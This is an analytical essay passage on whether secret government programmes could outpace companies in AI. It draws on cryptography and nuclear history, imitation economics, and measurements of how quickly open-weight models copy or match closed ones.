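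IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. They chose its lookup tables to resist the attack. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM decided this after discussions with the NSA, because disclosure would have revealed a powerful technique and weakened America's advantage over other countries.

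Outside researchers rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against another cipher in 1988, and Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Shamir published papers on it soon after. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir write that Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book went to press. The method had stayed secret for about 16 years. DES held up well against the published attack, which needed some 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

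Coppersmith's account concerns what IBM's researchers knew and does not say when the NSA first learned of the method, though people often cite the episode as an NSA lead. It may be better evidence that a state can get a company to keep quiet than that a state does better research. The secrecy was also imperfect, as outsiders worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, and many suspected that IBM's silence concealed a deliberate weakness.

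### Why the gap narrowed

When Hellman started work in the 1970s, his colleagues told him he was wasting his time. They said the NSA had a huge budget and a decades-long head start, so he would find nothing new, and if he did, the agency would classify it. He recalled this in March 2010 on a conference panel with Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA. *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010) quotes Snow making Turchin's argument: "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." Even so, Snow put the NSA's lead at only "a small handful of years".

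According to Pickens's *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, Snow described a huge gap in the 1980s but said the two sides were now very close together in a mature, slow-moving field. In IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*, he acknowledged that the agency's cryptographers had been losing ground for 20 years. So the agency lost most of its advantage while it had the most outside work to read.

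Shamir, also on the panel, doubted that the NSA had led in public-key cryptography at all. He had looked through hundreds of titles from its recently declassified journals and found no significant work on it. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terms. His reply is more plausible than it sounds, because GCHQ had called its version "non-secret encryption", so a search for "public key" would have missed Ellis's papers too.

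A later GCHQ project offers another comparison between secret and open research. From about 2007, academics looking for codes that could withstand quantum computers tried to make them efficient by using especially simple lattices (repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions). GCHQ was secretly doing the same. According to The Register (2014), GCHQ's scheme, Soliloquy, dates from 2007, and its researchers worked on a quantum attack against it from 2010 to 2013. They abandoned the scheme in 2013 and published a paper about it in October 2014.

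That paper only sketched the attack. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Tricky Path to Quantum-Safe Encryption* (2015), GCHQ stopped once it had strong evidence that an attack was possible, before working out many of the details. Academics worked out the part that runs on an ordinary computer by March 2015 and the quantum part by September. They might have taken much longer without GCHQ's hint, but some were already looking in that direction. The cr.yp.to blog's *A subfield-logarithm attack against ideal lattices* (2014) had proposed an attack on a related class of lattices eight months before GCHQ's paper. In an online discussion with Bernstein (2015), Chris Peikert noted that GCHQ's attack also broke an encryption scheme that academics had published in 2010.

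| Finding | In secret | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | about 6 years |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | about 16 years |
| Quantum attack on Soliloquy | 2013 or earlier | September 2015 | about 2 years, with a published hint |

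The longest gap in these cases is 16 years, and it opened when academic cryptography hardly existed. None of the cases supports the claim, made on internet forums, that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public cryptography. Snow's estimate is far lower. As a former official, he might have had reasons to understate the lead, but he could as easily have wanted to overstate it to flatter his old employer.

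The table could still understate what agencies know, since it can't include secrets that nobody outside has rediscovered and no agency has released. It could also overstate their general lead, because agencies have little reason to publicise what they learned from journals. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a middle position in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*. He finds it reasonable to assume that the NSA has some techniques academics lack, but also that these don't break public-key cryptography altogether, so longer keys would keep people safe. All this evidence fits a lead of several years in a few narrow areas, but not a lead of decades across the field.

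AI is much more like cryptography in 2010 than in 1970, when intelligence agencies had the field nearly to themselves. Diffie pointed out on the panel that the agencies still work on problems from real interception that outsiders can't legally study. Universities and companies built modern AI, so a state that started a secret programme now would begin behind them.

### The bomb and other technology races

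Advocates of a secret AI programme usually cite a different precedent, the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bomb. The physicists themselves began the secrecy. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring. American physicists did not arrange for a committee to review fission papers before publication until 1940. Their restraint helped keep the German programme on the wrong track, as the graphite measurement shows. But in 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

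The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lead of about four years. Spies shortened that lead, among them Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on the American design. The first Soviet bomb closely copied it. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the American lead to six or seven years.

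That is a considerable gain, but I would not credit secrecy with the first four years, because the United States kept its lead for that long even though the Soviet Union had the plans. The lead rested largely on factories, since Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a table of strategically important technology races for the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellite launches, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The gap between the first country and the second varied widely. The Soviet Union launched a satellite about four months before the United States and put a man in space a few weeks before. The American lead was about nine months for the hydrogen bomb, if one counts the Soviet device of August 1953 (many don't), and about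 five years for multiple warheads. These were secret programmes with enormous budgets, and in every case the nearest rival caught up in less than a decade. But the rivals were superpowers already spending heavily on the same goal. Other countries took far longer, and most never tried.

### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Copying weapons may have become harder since then. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that a country can't copy them just by obtaining the plans or an example. It also needs specialised laboratories, test facilities and suppliers, many of which serve no other industry, so ordinary economic growth does not provide them. And it needs know-how that engineers acquire by solving thousands of small problems and never fully write down.

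"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany answered Britain's new battleship, HMS Dreadnought, with comparable ships within a few years, using the shipyards and steelworks it already had. China has spent much longer trying to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, and has struggled especially with the engines, despite extensive espionage.

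A state programme could lose its blueprints and keep its lead if frontier AI is as hard to copy as a stealth fighter. A trained model is clearly easier to copy, because its weights contain everything it learned in training, while a fighter's blueprints don't contain the skill of the people who machine its turbine blades. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to training a successor to a stolen model, which requires people who know why the first one worked, and to making the chips, where a country faces much the same difficulty as in copying a jet engine.

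### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that the US government would have a state AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a few hundred of the best researchers moving to a secure location. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The commission proposed giving multiyear contracts to the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than building a state laboratory to compete with them.

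Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, spent a year working out how such a project might run and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and data-centre builders. Their main argument concerns theft. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so that "there is no lead for us to lose" until someone secures the labs. They think China may learn of an American breakthrough before the US government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. In the scenario that worries them most, China waits until a lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, sabotages the lab and lets Chinese companies finish the work.

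Harris and Harris propose building a new data centre with security designed in from the start, clearing it of compromised parts and combining it with operations against foreign projects. They admit this would be expensive and slow. China makes many key data-centre components, and moving production home would take years. A large fraction of the researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, whom Harris and Harris regard as a security risk. A project that excluded them would lose much of its talent.

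It is hard to know how far to trust this account, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders and the published version blacks out some passages. The documented thefts it cites, such as one by a former Google engineer, show that secrets leak, but not that every lab has lost everything. If the account is right about the leaks, though, its conclusion does not depend on state scientists being cleverer than company ones, because the government would be adding security to a lead that companies had already built.

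Secrecy can also make a programme itself less innovative. *Secret Innovation* (2024), an article in *International Organization*, notes that scholars broadly agree that organisations innovate more when their employees share ideas freely with each other. Secret programmes usually tell people only what they need for their own task. The article studies two CIA programmes: CORONA, which produced the first American spy satellites, and MKULTRA, which tried to master mind control. Both were long shots that secrecy shielded from outside critics. CORONA succeeded spectacularly, but MKULTRA did not. In a 1989 essay discussed in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy's long-term harm outweighs its benefits, even in a contest with an adversary.

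In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open models. That November the president signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and, with companies as partners, to use AI on them to speed up research. The mission could help American science a good deal, but unlike the Manhattan Project it is a publicly announced research programme, not a closed effort to overtake the companies at building general AI.

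A government may not need to overtake private companies in AI. Armed forces use electricity, steel and computers that private industry makes for everyone, and they keep secret only what they build with them. An agency could treat AI the same way, by buying the best general model and secretly adding its own data and tools. It might then have the best system for a particular military job without ever having led in AI.

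### Whether anyone could hide it

A secret programme that set out to beat the companies would have to match their spending or find a much cheaper method. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at about $725 billion. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, much of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The companies' figure is about 54 times as large.

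The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and the Pentagon's leaves out classified work. But classified spending is limited too. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budgets, which has lately been a little over $100 billion a year. Even if the agencies spent all of it on data centres, they would be spending about a seventh as much as the four companies.

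The buildings would be hard to hide. If each of the 100,000-plus GPUs behind Astra needs one to two kilowatts including cooling, together they draw at least 100 to 200 megawatts, or one and a half to three times the 65 megawatts of the NSA's large data centre in Utah. *Wired* described the Utah site in detail in 2012, before it opened. Satellites can photograph such places, utilities have to supply their power, and only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips. Good researchers are conspicuous too, because they have publications, former colleagues and competing job offers. If several hundred left the field at once, somebody would notice and suspect a secret programme, as Flyorov did.

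None of this stops a state from hiding what a visible data centre is used for. It could say the data centre was for weather forecasting or nuclear simulation, or it could rent capacity from a cloud company under a classified contract. It could also quietly get a company's internal model before the public does, or take over the company, though either way it would be acquiring a lead that the company had built. A programme that found a way to train frontier models with a hundredth of the usual computing power would have much less hardware to hide, so a small secret team with a better idea is much harder to rule out than a secret organisation on the scale of OpenAI.

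### What silence can show

Turchin thinks searching open sources for the most serious government AI projects is useless because the data will be secret. Their aims and methods probably can't be found that way, but their electricity use probably can. The more likely a programme would be to leave evidence, the more a lack of evidence counts against its existence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that a state is secretly running a frontier-scale programme at 10%. Outsiders would have a 20% chance of seeing no sign of a programme if there were one, and a 95% chance if there were none, allowing for some false alarms. Seeing no sign should then lower this person's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If the question were instead about a small team with a secret method, which outsiders would fail to notice 90% of the time, seeing no sign should lower the estimate only from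 10% to about 9.5%.

Waiting for disclosure doesn't help much either. GCHQ took nearly 28 years to reveal what Ellis wrote in 1970, and at that pace a secret from 2026 would come out in the 2050s.

An agency's actions can be more informative than its publications. Turchin gives the example of the British, who built machines to break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. He thinks they could tell they were ahead, because if Germany had been equally good at code-breaking, it would have realised how weak its own codes were and changed them. Similar reasoning applies to the Pentagon, which in 2025 gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency with much better models of its own would have less reason to buy theirs, although it might still want them for routine work or as cover.

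## How quickly rivals copy a new result

GCHQ and IBM could keep some cryptographic results secret for years because outsiders often did not know there was anything to look for. AI companies sell what they make, so their rivals learn of a new capability on the day of its release at the latest. After that, how long the company stays ahead depends on how quickly rivals can copy it.

### Copying in older industries

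In a study published in 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied how long it took, and how much it cost, to copy 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating companies estimated the time and cost for the other 14. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, counted imitation time from the start of the copier's own applied research to the day its product went on sale. He counted everything the copier spent over that period as imitation cost, including spending on factories and marketing.

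On average, copiers needed about 65% of the innovator's money and 70% of its time, but the spread was wide. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, copying took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time for about half the products. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with similar products, which a rival could not find in any patent.

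Patents gave limited protection against copying. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, and rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the company would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

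Early news of a project can matter more than fast copying. Suppose an innovator takes 36 months to develop a product and a rival needs 25 months to copy it, about 70% as long. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, it finishes 25 months behind. If it hears about the project 15 months in and starts then, it finishes only 4 months behind. This generously assumes the rival would still need only 25 months, despite having no finished product to examine for the first 21, but it shows how a company can lose most of its lead before it sells anything.

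AI copiers do not have to build a factory for each new product, so these ratios probably overstate what they need. Mansfield measured copying time from when the copier began work, while the AI copying times below start when the original developer made its result known. A follower that was already working on the problem will therefore seem to copy very quickly.

### Results that came with a full paper

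In June 2017 eight Google researchers described the Transformer in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*, and Google released code for it. Their contribution was a network that relied almost entirely on attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh which other words matter for the one it is processing. They had built on other people's published work, and *A History of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they did not invent attention.

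Copying the Transformer took almost no time because anyone could run Google's code. In June 2018, OpenAI published GPT, a Transformer that it had first trained to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adjusted for particular tasks. The main training run took a month on eight GPUs. Four months later, Google built on GPT with BERT, which also learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being adjusted, but predicted missing words from the words on both sides. BERT beat GPT on a standard set of language tests.

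OpenAI then made its models much larger and turned them into ChatGPT. In a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the Transformer paper, and that it was too scared to release chatbots because they say "dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*).

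By Brin's account, Google's mistake was failing to use its own invention. But publication made that failure much more damaging, since a company can safely be slow with an idea that nobody else has. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, OpenAI would have had to find something similar itself, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the weights of the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. Its paper still explained the design and how OpenAI had gathered the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Six months later, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica with similar test scores. They had rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, adapted another group's public code and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.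 OpenAI released the withheld weights that November.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traced how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months, but didn't disclose it for another year. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months and was about 2% less accurate on average. Cottier estimates that computing, including trial runs, cost OpenAI $49 million and Meta $6 million. Meta spent less partly because chips had improved. He estimates that the core team had 25 people at OpenAI and 11 at Meta.

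Copying GPT-3 took either seven months or almost two years, depending on the rival. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. In Cottier's view, they had lacked only the insight into how useful such a model would be and how predictably models improve as they get larger. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also had that insight once OpenAI published, but its attempt to replicate GPT-3 in full failed.

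Cottier also estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would save a copier about 8% of its computing costs. EleutherAI saved about a month on a smaller model by using those settings, but lost about two months because no suitable code was public. Meta, which had more resources, lost only about two weeks for the same reason. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, another developer would have taken about 6 months (with a range of 1 to 18) to make either discovery. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a strong rival learned more from the announcement than from the published details.

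Few followers tried to reproduce GPT-3 exactly. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a post in Cottier's series, finds that until OPT-175B, developers mostly arrived at similar models through incremental research, which means they slightly changed an existing method and trained their own version. A developer working this way may build a better model than the original without first reproducing it.

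### Results that came with less

In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper in *Nature* included a detailed outline of the algorithms but no code, and scientists could use the model only through a website with daily limits. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, about four months after the paper, and reported a success rate of 77% on a drug-binding test where AlphaFold 3 had scored 76%. In November, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with its weights and training code. The group reported that training AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1. DeepMind released its own code that same month and made the weights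 available to academics.

The copiers had a good outline, and most of the data they needed was in a public archive of protein structures. OpenAI gave its rivals far less information when it released o1-preview in September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which OpenAI said it had trained the model to do through reinforcement learning. Two graphs showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model or what data it used, and it hid the raw reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons.

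OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, 4.3 months later, and published both its weights and an account of its method. DeepSeek later said that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million to train the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or the full cost of earlier experiments.

DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It was already well on the way, so the 4.3 months don't measure how long it would take to copy o1 from scratch. The lag also depends on what counts as a match. On the tests SemiAnalysis chose, the first R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

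Two cases from 2026 concern models that carry out long tasks such as programming or online research. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The American companies had published little about how they trained Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. But it is hard to tell from these scores when a copier has caught up. GPT-5.2 had beaten Opus 4.5 on these tests, yet SemiAnalysis thought Opus gave users a better experience, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

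| Original | What outsiders had | Follower | Time | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Paper and code | GPT, June 2018 | 12 months, to extend it | 8 GPUs for a month |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and smaller versions | Brown graduates' replica, August 2019 | 6 months | About $50,000 in computing |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | — |
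| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | About $6 million in computing |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper without code, limited website | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | — |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Product and two graphs | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | $294,000 plus the base model |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Product | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | — |

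Copying did not take longer as developers disclosed less. Secrecy may still have slowed copying, because later followers had more money, better free software and more experienced staff than earlier ones, and could also train on other models' answers. R1 provides some evidence that publication still speeds up copying. Within a week of DeepSeek releasing R1 and describing its method, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the central idea for about $30 in computing, though only in a small model that learned a number puzzle.

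### Knowing only that something works

A rival that knows a goal is achievable has more reason to keep trying when its own attempts fail. Suppose a laboratory can think of ten approaches to a problem and gives a 50% chance that one of them will work, and a 50% chance that none will. It tries five and they all fail. The chance that one of the remaining five will work is now

*(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3*

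and the chance that the next one will is a fifth of that, or about 7%. Its managers might reasonably give up. A second laboratory has the same list and the same five failures, but has seen a competitor's product and knows that one of the ten must work. Its next attempt has a 20% chance. The example assumes that the right approach is on the list, which a real laboratory could not know, but even a less certain one would have more reason to continue.

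DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two failed attempts to improve the model's reasoning. Its researchers tried rewarding the model for each correct step, and they tried having it search through possible continuations, as a chess program does. Outsiders had suspected that OpenAI was using one of these methods. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, which rewarded the model mainly for a correct final answer and let it work out how to get there. In an early version, this raised the score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI's graphs did not reveal this method, but they gave anyone who was stuck good reason to believe that reinforcement learning would work.

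### What happened to one published method

The algorithm behind R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows what rivals do with a method once they can read it. DeepSeek had published it in February 2024 as a cheaper variant of an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. OpenAI's algorithm uses a second network to estimate what to expect, and that network may be as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the rest of the group:

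*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)*

Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change in one step. If one answer out of four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

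Alibaba was using GRPO for its mathematics models by September 2024. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported scoring only 30 on the AIME when they used it to train one of Alibaba's open models. DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. Evidently a team could follow the published description and still miss something important. The researchers made several changes, such as skipping questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, and reached 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They then published their code and data.

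Researchers in Singapore found another flaw that same month. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so they proposed leaving that step out. In July, Alibaba published a variant that limited changes at the level of whole answers instead of single words, which made the training of large models more stable. DeepSeek had given competitors a useful method, and within 18 months they had published several improvements that DeepSeek could read.

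A method can also spread from someone who has no large model. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, published the Muon optimiser online in late 2024. An optimiser is the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data. By February 2025 Moonshot had adapted Muon to larger models and reported that it needed about half as much computing as the standard optimiser. In July, about nine months after Jordan published Muon, Moonshot released its flagship model, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and which it had trained with a further modified version of the optimiser.

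### Copying from a model's answers

Distillation lets a follower skip much of this work. The follower collects answers from a stronger model, discards any that fail a check, such as running the code, and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word. In reinforcement learning, a model might write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. A worked solution gives the weaker model feedback on every word, and the model doesn't first have to solve the problem by luck.

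DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on examples produced by DeepSeek's R1. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford trained a similar Alibaba model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

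Such results are possible only if the weaker model already has most of the necessary knowledge. Earlier enthusiasm for cheap copying had overlooked this. In April 2023 a Google engineer warned colleagues in a memo that open-source developers were "lapping us" and that neither Google nor OpenAI could win the race. The leaked memo, which SemiAnalysis published in May as *We Have No Moat*, cited people running language models on a phone. Later that month Berkeley researchers tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters thought the imitations were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests found that they had picked up its confident style and little of its factual knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help much more than additional imitation.

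A follower that relies on distillation has to wait until the leader releases its model, and the model's answers are less useful for training if its reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's raw chains of reasoning, because OpenAI never showed them to customers.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI first said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of still trying to do so, and said that people linked to the company had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic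 also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained text written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have benefited indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, said he could not be certain that DeepSeek had avoided using OpenAI's outputs. But other laboratories had since got good results with DeepSeek's method, which suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed to use them.

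Anthropic's figures are large or small depending on the stage of training. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would produce 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot said it trained Kimi K2. But 16 million exchanges would be a huge collection for the later stage, in which a model learns particular skills. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, thought 150,000 exchanges would have had almost no effect on DeepSeek's next model, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's much larger collections could have helped those companies.

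Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind Anthropic's claims, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the three developers and used the episode to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Still, it is quite plausible that the developers collected the answers, since doing so is cheap and useful. There is hardly any public evidence of how much time it saved them. The history of GRPO shows that Chinese laboratories can also find and improve methods for themselves.

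### Matching an old result and passing the leader

The investor Tunguz observes in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (2026) that open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones but "have not materially led".

SemiAnalysis's figures show that open models have consistently taken between two and three release intervals to catch up with the leaders. An open model took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a period when OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average. In the next period the average interval was 120 days, and R1 took 8.5 months to catch up. In the period that began with Opus 4.5, the interval fell to 51 days, and Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus in 4.8 months. Followers became more than three times as fast, but the leaders sped up by about as much. Followers may still have gained ground, because each release may now be a smaller step. Epoch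 AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months since January 2026, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

Measuring from release dates also makes the leader's advantage look shorter than it is. SemiAnalysis notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis supposes, it had the model for 114 days before releasing Fable. A follower that matches a model four months after its release could therefore be doing so almost eight months after the developer first had it.

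Some followers have passed the developers they learned from. OpenAI passed Google using Google's Transformer, Google passed OpenAI with BERT, and DeepMind passed OpenAI with Gopher. Each added new research and had the staff and computers to test it at or near the largest scale of the time. Google and DeepMind needed only months, so a leader can lose its place soon after showing that something works if a rival of similar strength is following its research.

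By August 2026, about ten weeks after Claude Fable 5's release, the open-weight model Kimi K3 may have outscored it on SemiAnalysis's tests. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it. They also warned that developers can raise their scores on public tests by training models on very similar tasks.

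## How far open models trail closed ones

Some followers have matched a closed model in about four months, while others have taken almost two years. Since 2025, several groups have estimated the usual lag of open-weight models, with results ranging from about three months to about ten. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they measure the lag.

### How to measure a lag

Evaluators measure the gap by choosing a score on a benchmark and comparing the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

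Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on this index. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than K2.6, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it was released.

These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI puts K2.6 between 148 and 159 and Gemini 3 Pro between 151 and 161, so the two may be equally good. To account for this, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, giving an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

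The measured lag also depends on which days an evaluator counts. Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, and it grows by a day for each day without a better open model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measures it only on days when a new best open model comes out, which is when it is shortest. If a new best open model came out every two months, each 3.4 months behind on its first day, the lag averaged over all days would be 4.4 months.

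Both methods measure how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open model available. A company deciding whether to keep a technique secret would rather know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. When K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 157.7, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score.

Averaging only the forward-looking lags that have already ended is misleading. Suppose closed models reach one level in January and a higher one in March, and open models reach the lower level in June and the higher one the following January. The lags are five and ten months, but an average taken in the autumn would include only the five-month lag. When the gap is growing, the missing lags are the long ones. Backward-looking figures avoid this problem, but they compare open models with closed models that are already months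 old.

### The measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or 3.5 months in its detailed calculation (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). This was an average across capability levels, while the four-month figure from May 2026 was an average across days, so some of the apparent increase may come from the change of method.

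In a separate comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Epoch AI says the Chinese lag closely resembles the lag between open and closed models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Chinese lag is longer partly because American open models, above all Meta's Llama, shorten only the open lag. Epoch AI also used a different rule for ties in this comparison, treating two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other.

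The US government tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in May 2026. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))*

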